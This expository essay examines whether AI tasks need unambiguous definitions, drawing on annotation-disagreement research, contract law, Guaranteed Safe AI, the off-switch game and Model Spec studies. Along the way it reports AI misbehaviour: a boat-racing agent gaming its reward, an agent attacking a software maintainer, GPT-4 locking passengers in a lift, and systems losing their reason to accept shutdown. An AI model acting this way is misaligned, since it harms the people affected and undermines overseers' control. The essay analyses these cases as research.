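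In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, fifty people rated on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. The researchers set aside ten of each pair's ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a bell curve with a single peak, as they would expect from random errors around one true answer. The other could have several peaks. For most pairs, the models predicted the ten ratings about equally well. Where they differed, the one that allowed several peaks usually did better, so part of the disagreement was reproducible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that about 20% of the pairs had a non-trivial second peak.

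Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that AI models should predict the whole distribution of human judgments. But a second peak in that distribution doesn't necessarily mean that people read the sentence in two ways. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, traced some disagreements to uncertainty about a sentence's meaning and others to annotators' biases or the design of the task.

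Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues ran a competition in predicting such disagreements, which they describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025). In one item, four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, is more than two points from every answer.

Systems could predict either the share of people giving each answer or each person's answer. One way to score the shares is to add up the errors. If 60% of people report the mean and 40% the median, a prediction of 50% for each has an error of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A prediction that everyone will report the mean has an error of 0.8. The two tasks are related. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models predict individual annotators' answers, then combined the predictions into a competitive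 estimate of the shares.

Later work has shown that a single agreement figure can hide a lot of disagreement. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), three raters scored code summaries. Their overall agreement was 0.50 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but all three gave the same score to only 30% to 64% of the summaries, depending on the criterion. In *GAIN* (2026), people decided whether to follow a rule, depart from it or refer the matter to someone else. Their agreement was only 0.11, and the researchers judged a majority vote unsuitable as an answer key.

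AI models are an imperfect substitute for asking people. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models were less certain about messages that human annotators disagreed on, so their uncertainty could help locate contested items. But larger models were more confident than smaller ones and differed more from people.

The distribution of people's answers is a good answer key for a question about what people would say, but not for a question where people can be wrong. In the Linda experiment, 85% of students chose the option that probability theory rules out. Scored against the distribution of their answers, a solver who was certain of the correct option would have an error of 1.7 out of a possible 2.

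### Reading unclear terms against the drafter

Contract law handles a similar problem with a rule called *contra proferentem*. If a term has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the one that is worse for the party who wrote it, though courts often do this only when other evidence hasn't settled the meaning. An insurer that wrote "pollution" without saying whether it covers fumes inside a building could lose a case over that term. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 includes a version of the rule that gives consumers the more favourable meaning.

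The usual justification for reading ambiguous wording against its drafter is that the drafter could have prevented the dispute by writing more clearly. So could a task's author, and the corresponding rule is to credit any reasonable reading of the task. Buchanan and colleagues adopted a similar convention for their repairs, that the tests should accept any solution that satisfies the task as written.

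A benchmark's maintainers can change a task's text for later solvers, unlike a court, which has to settle a dispute about a text that both parties have already signed. In one Terminal-Bench task, the tests required a database file to stay identical to the last byte, but the instructions did not mention this. The maintainers added the requirement to the instructions. It would be fair to credit solvers who broke the rule before it was stated and to hold later solvers to it.

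The legal rule also depends on someone recognising that the term is unclear. In the insurance experiments, people on both sides of a disputed term thought most others agreed with them. A judge with that belief may see no ambiguity to resolve. An author ruling on complaints about their own task also has the disadvantage of knowing the intended answer, so someone else should decide whether a solver's reading was reasonable.

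### The cost of a clearer task

Adding detail can give away the solution. If a task tests whether an analyst will notice that a 90-second response means a failed request, telling the analyst to exclude failed requests removes the test. But omitting that instruction is fair only if the analyst can find out about the 90-second cut-off, for example from the website's settings. BenchGuard similarly instructs its models to ignore details that an agent can discover from the files, such as column names, but to report unstated choices of method that it can't discover.

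Loosening the tests is sometimes better than lengthening the prompt. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a virtual computer that accepts keyboard input from another program. The tests connect to it through a file at a specific path that the original prompt did not give. Wang and colleagues suggest either stating the path or changing the tests to find whatever connection the agent set up. Changing the tests is more work, but it keeps the prompt closer to what a colleague would write.

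Reviewers can also ask for unnecessary detail. In BenchGuard's bioinformatics set, an expert had added a requirement that an answer be a decimal, not a percentage, although the grader accepted both. When engineers reviewed 30 automatically built tasks for *Benchmark Factory* (2026), they rated six as poor. Four of these were unclear or left too much out, and two specified too much. Leaving details out did more harm to the grading. In all five verdicts that the engineers called wrong, the grader had failed an agent over something the task did not mention.

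Reviewers don't always agree on whether a gap is real. In one task that Wang and colleagues audited, an agent had to give sources for a list of AI models, with official websites preferred. For one model, the answer key accepted only a private individual's copy of the code. The auditor called this a major fault, but the human reviewer disagreed. In a related judgment, three experts in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) labelled comments on code as real bugs, valid suggestions or noise. Each pair of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments.

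Good guidelines may reduce such disagreement. Annotators for *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) judged whether descriptions of research ideas were complete enough to implement, and agreed in 92% of real cases and 96% of artificial ones. When reviewers still disagree about a gap and the missing detail is not what the task is testing, adding a sentence will usually take less effort than continuing to argue.

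## Do AI systems need unambiguous definitions?

Once somebody has found a gap in a task, one more sentence usually closes it. But many gaps come to light only after a sound program has failed a test or an agent has attacked the wrong target. It is tempting to conclude that AI systems need unambiguous definitions from the start. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An AI system has only the text and context that people give it.
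2. Where these allow several readings, the system acts on one of them.
3. Acting on an unintended reading causes harm or spoils a measurement.
4. So people must define an AI system's tasks without ambiguity.

This fits the agent that took a website's "average" response time to mean the median and so left a slow site alone. In a benchmark, the agent would have lost a mark for the same choice.

However, the conclusion doesn't follow from these three premises alone. An author has reason to remove an ambiguity only if that is possible and takes less effort than other remedies, such as letting the agent ask. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that authors can write complete definitions with reasonable effort, and most of the serious objections concern this assumption.

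### The case for exact specifications

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for exactness in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of dangerous AI systems to give numerical safety guarantees, as engineers can for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They doubt that testing can supply such guarantees for AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got round its safeguards within a day.

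Their alternative has three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of whatever the AI system does. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't, assuming the world model is right. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%, so an exact specification doesn't guarantee safety unless the world model is also accurate.

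Their strongest argument is about measures that stand in for words like "harm". Suppose a developer measures harm by the number of complaints. The two normally rise and fall together, but a system that searches hard for ways to reduce complaints may find that hiding the complaint form works best. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The better a system is at searching, the more accurate its specification has to be. More capable models also understand people better, but that helps only if they act on that understanding.

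Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 2, an opaque AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. Useful guarantees don't require level 7. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers can also define safety for a whole self-driving car even if they can't define correct behaviour for the part that recognises objects.

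A safety limit can also avoid borderline cases, which a task often can't. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, but a developer can forbid everything that isn't clearly harmless, although this also blocks some harmless actions. Similarly, an engineer who wants no slow responses can require all of them to take less than a second. A solver who has to report the slow responses can't avoid borderline cases this way, because they must classify every response as slow or not slow.

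Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this plan since 2024. The original hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann describes how the aims had changed by May 2026. She now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, and AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected. The agency has moved £18 million from adapting machine-learning models to building tools for formal modelling and proof.

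The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is a good precedent. In an earlier American project, formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann also lists power grids, medical devices and scientific models as possible applications, but not a general-purpose assistant.

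As AI agents take over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The same limit applies to Lean, whose kernel can't check whether a statement captures the intended question. The programme therefore also funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks.

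### What a model already knows

The premise that an AI system has only the task's text and context fits a system that starts from nothing. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The room was empty during training, but now a vase stands in the way. The robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't depend on vases. A person paid by the box will walk round the vase, even if their contract doesn't mention vases either.

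In this respect a language model is more like the person, because it has learned from human text that people dislike having their things broken. This helps explain why models in Yang and colleagues' experiment met many requirements that nobody had stated. But a model can't infer from what authors usually want that one particular author leaves out failed requests after 90 seconds.

Knowing the norm is also only one reason the hired person avoids the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention that the person could have to pay for the damage, lose the job, get a bad reputation and feel guilty. In the British tests, Claude Mythos 5 could work out that attacking a software maintainer was out of scope, but only an explicit prohibition stopped most of its attacks.

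The second premise, that a system acts on one reading, is not always true. A model can also ask which reading the author meant or answer every reading, though agents often do neither. The third premise is true only when the readings lead to different results, and even then the harm is small if the author can quickly undo the wrong result.

### Cases that nobody has imagined

In his 1945 essay "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt that complete definitions are possible. Suppose you say there is a cat next door, and the animal later grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. We have never had to decide whether the word "cat" would still apply.

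Waismann called this feature of words "open texture", the possibility that a word that has been clear in every case so far will be unclear in a new one. He distinguished it from vagueness. An author can remove the vagueness of "slow" by giving a threshold, but a longer definition of "cat" covers only the oddities its author has thought of, and others may turn up. Waismann was writing about words for things we observe. The definition of a prime number, by contrast, settles in advance whether any whole number is prime.

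In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules, using the example of a ban on taking vehicles into a public park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a Second World War truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful whether the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that we need to know a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear.

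In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that we shouldn't even want rules detailed enough to settle every case in advance, because lawmakers don't know all the future facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they have never considered. For example, lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park want it to be peaceful, but they haven't weighed that peace against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Someone has to make that choice when the first toy car arrives.

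This is a deeper problem than a gap between an author's intention and the text, because the author has no intention to write down. Suppose a company tells its AI agent never to share customer data with third parties. The agent could pass part of a job to another firm's AI agent, which runs on the company's own computers. The manager who wrote the rule may never have considered whether that counts as sharing. If so, more careful drafting could not have settled the question, and the agent would do best to ask.

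Open texture doesn't excuse every unclear instruction. The author who wrote "average" had decided on the mean and could simply have written "mean".

### Contracts with gaps

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side expects delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas arrive rotten, although the contract looks complete without these exceptions.

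Contracts have such gaps because people can't foresee everything, and thinking through remote possibilities takes time. Parties may also leave out a clause if a court couldn't check the facts it depends on. Sometimes they deliberately leave a matter open because they will know more later, and expect to renegotiate or let a court decide.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards used to train AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons, and that this is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system circled targets that earned points and never finished the race.

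Making part of a definition more exact can produce worse results. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 with the example of teachers' pay. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A fixed salary may work better, although it rewards neither. Likewise, a developer who rewards a self-driving car precisely for speed and only roughly for letting other drivers in may get a fast and inconsiderate car. This argument applies less directly to written instructions than to rewards, because a model that reads "be quick but considerate" isn't rewarded for each second it saves.

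Contracts work despite their gaps because laws and customs supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need similar outside support, and they think that building in a fixed set of norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, whether it matters that a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase depends on the circumstances. The vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, unless the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery.

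A supporter of exact definitions can reply that some contracts are much longer than others because businesses spend more on drafting when a dispute would ruin them. On this view, a definition that can't cover everything should still cover the failures that would do the most damage.

### Learning the goal from people

Another approach is to design a system that doesn't need a definition of its goal. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI system receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The system starts out uncertain about the goal and has to learn it from the person's instructions, choices and corrections.

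In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed why such uncertainty gives a system a reason to accept correction. Suppose an agent believes that restarting a website has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Restarting it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the agent first gives the owner a chance to stop it, and the owner knows which case is true, the −20 becomes 0 and the average rises to 7.

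In general, let U be the value of the action to the owner. An agent that decides alone can expect the larger of E[U] and 0, where E means the average over the agent's beliefs. An agent that lets the owner decide can expect E[max(U, 0)], which is never less. The two are equal when the agent is certain whether the action would help or harm, because the owner would then make the same choice as the agent. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, letting the owner decide can be worse than deciding alone.

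The main objection is that the agent may become certain of the wrong goal. To learn from people's behaviour, it needs assumptions about how that behaviour relates to what they want. Someone who wants to lose weight but eats crisps every evening may value the crisps more than the weight loss, or may lack self-control. Watching them for another hundred evenings won't show which. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, can't uniquely identify a person's goals, and that many learning methods are very sensitive to wrong assumptions. In 2018, Ryan Carey constructed examples in which errors in such a system's assumptions removed its reason to accept a shutdown.

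Assistance games therefore avoid defining the goal but still require a description of how people reveal their goals. The system could stay uncertain about that description too, but it would then need a further assumption about how to revise it. The approach gives a good reason to think that an assistant can serve a goal nobody has fully defined, but the results about accepting correction are mainly theoretical.

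### Principles that models have to interpret

AI companies already use principles written in ordinary language to govern their models. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a model judges which of two responses better follows a principle, and the company uses these judgments to train an assistant. The principle therefore describes how the assistant should behave and is also the standard the grading model applies. If the principle can be read two ways, the grading model may reward different readings at different times.

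In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to play a lift-operating robot under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. A passenger had told the robot that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there now risked doing more harm than good.

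The team then took 56 rules from a version of Claude's constitution and had five models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a strict standard, since if each model gave a stray verdict only 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the cases. But for two rules, including one requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations.

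Courts have ways of dealing with unclear laws, and He and colleagues tried two of them. The first was to give all the judges the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though not every method helped with every rule.

The second was to rewrite the rules. The team measured disagreement by prompting one model with 12 methods of interpretation and calculating the entropy of its verdicts. If a share P of the verdicts are "compliant", the entropy is −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 0 when the verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly.

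| Original rule: a response must | Entropy | Rewritten rule: a response must | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.016 |

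Most of the people who compared these versions saw no substantial change of meaning, but the rule about torture did change. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so judges could disagree about whether it complied with the original wording, but it obviously complies with the new one. Judges can therefore agree more because a rule has become easier to satisfy. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may still not match what the rule's author intended.

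Principles can also conflict with each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Twelve models' responses diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. The researchers built the requests to cause trouble, so this figure doesn't measure how often models diverge in ordinary use. The models also came from four companies with different principles.

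A better test of the principles themselves involved five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the company's Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged whether each response complied. All five responses failed in 0.7% of the cases where they differed least and in 9.7% of the cases where they differed most. If five very different responses all break the rules, there may be no response that follows all of them. For example, answering a risky question can break a safety rule, while refusing can break the rule to assume good intentions. But the five models may also share a fault from OpenAI's training.

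The judges often disagreed too. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses, compared with about 52% expected from random verdicts with the same overall share of failures. In one case, a parent wanted a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 found nothing false in the response, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. "Factual" can mean either free of false statements or giving a fair picture of the facts.

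Zhang and colleagues also consider it a weakness that a rule can permit very different responses. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer ways to stay protected. The second response is more helpful, but a rule can permit both without being ambiguous. For example, the instruction "Name a prime number above 100" is unambiguous even though it has many correct answers.

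OpenAI's latest Model Spec revision, from October 2026, relies more openly on judgment. The company writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants.

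OpenAI also limits this judgment. It warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and ask for clarification when necessary. If it thinks the user may regret something, such as an angry email, it can say so, but the user decides.

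Some of the new rules are specific. Models must not get around a prohibition indirectly, a rule that would cover the flight changes in the airline test. They must also treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. A model that obeyed this rule could not justify attacking a software maintainer by deciding that the maintainer was fictional. So although OpenAI has replaced some rules with judgment, it still sets rules in advance for some questions where a model's misjudgment could do serious damage.

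Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because the considerations in each one all point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. It is also too early to say how well the approach works. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Two claims in one slogan

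The claim that AI systems need unambiguous definitions can mean that a grader needs one standard for judging every attempt, or that a working assistant needs one definite reading of every task. The objections apply differently to each meaning.

| Objection | A grader needs one standard | An assistant needs one definite reading |
|---|---|---|
| Models share people's background | Little effect, since models may still guess differently | Weakens the claim for ordinary requests |
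| Models can ask | Little effect, since someone must still judge the result | Weakens the claim if the model notices the gap |
| New cases reveal open texture | Matters when a solver finds an unforeseen kind of solution | Strong, since new cases keep arriving |
| Complete definitions cost too much | Weak, since the author can drop a bad task | Strong, since the work still has to be done |
| Models can learn goals from people | Little effect | Weakens the claim if the model's assumptions about people are right |

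The claim about graders holds despite most of these objections. A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, so its author needs to settle only the cases those tasks raise. A single standard can accept more than one answer, with a separate key for each reading or credit for asking a sensible question, as long as the grader treats every solver alike. Otherwise, the scores reflect the grader's choices as well as the solvers' ability.

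The claim about assistants is too strong. People give each other incomplete instructions all day, and an assistant that refused to work from them would be nearly useless. A narrower, more defensible claim is that an assistant needs exact limits on actions that would do serious and lasting damage, at least when someone can specify those actions in advance. Such a limit suits the DNA synthesizer because its makers can list the pathogens they know about. "Never do anything harmful" would be a poor limit, because people disagree about what counts as harm in the difficult cases.

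Training connects the two claims. Suppose a company wants its assistant to ask what "average" means when the mean and the median would lead to different decisions, and otherwise to proceed without asking. During training, graders have to reward the question when the choice matters and discourage it when it doesn't. If one grader rewards every question and another penalises them all, the assistant will get contradictory signals about when to ask.
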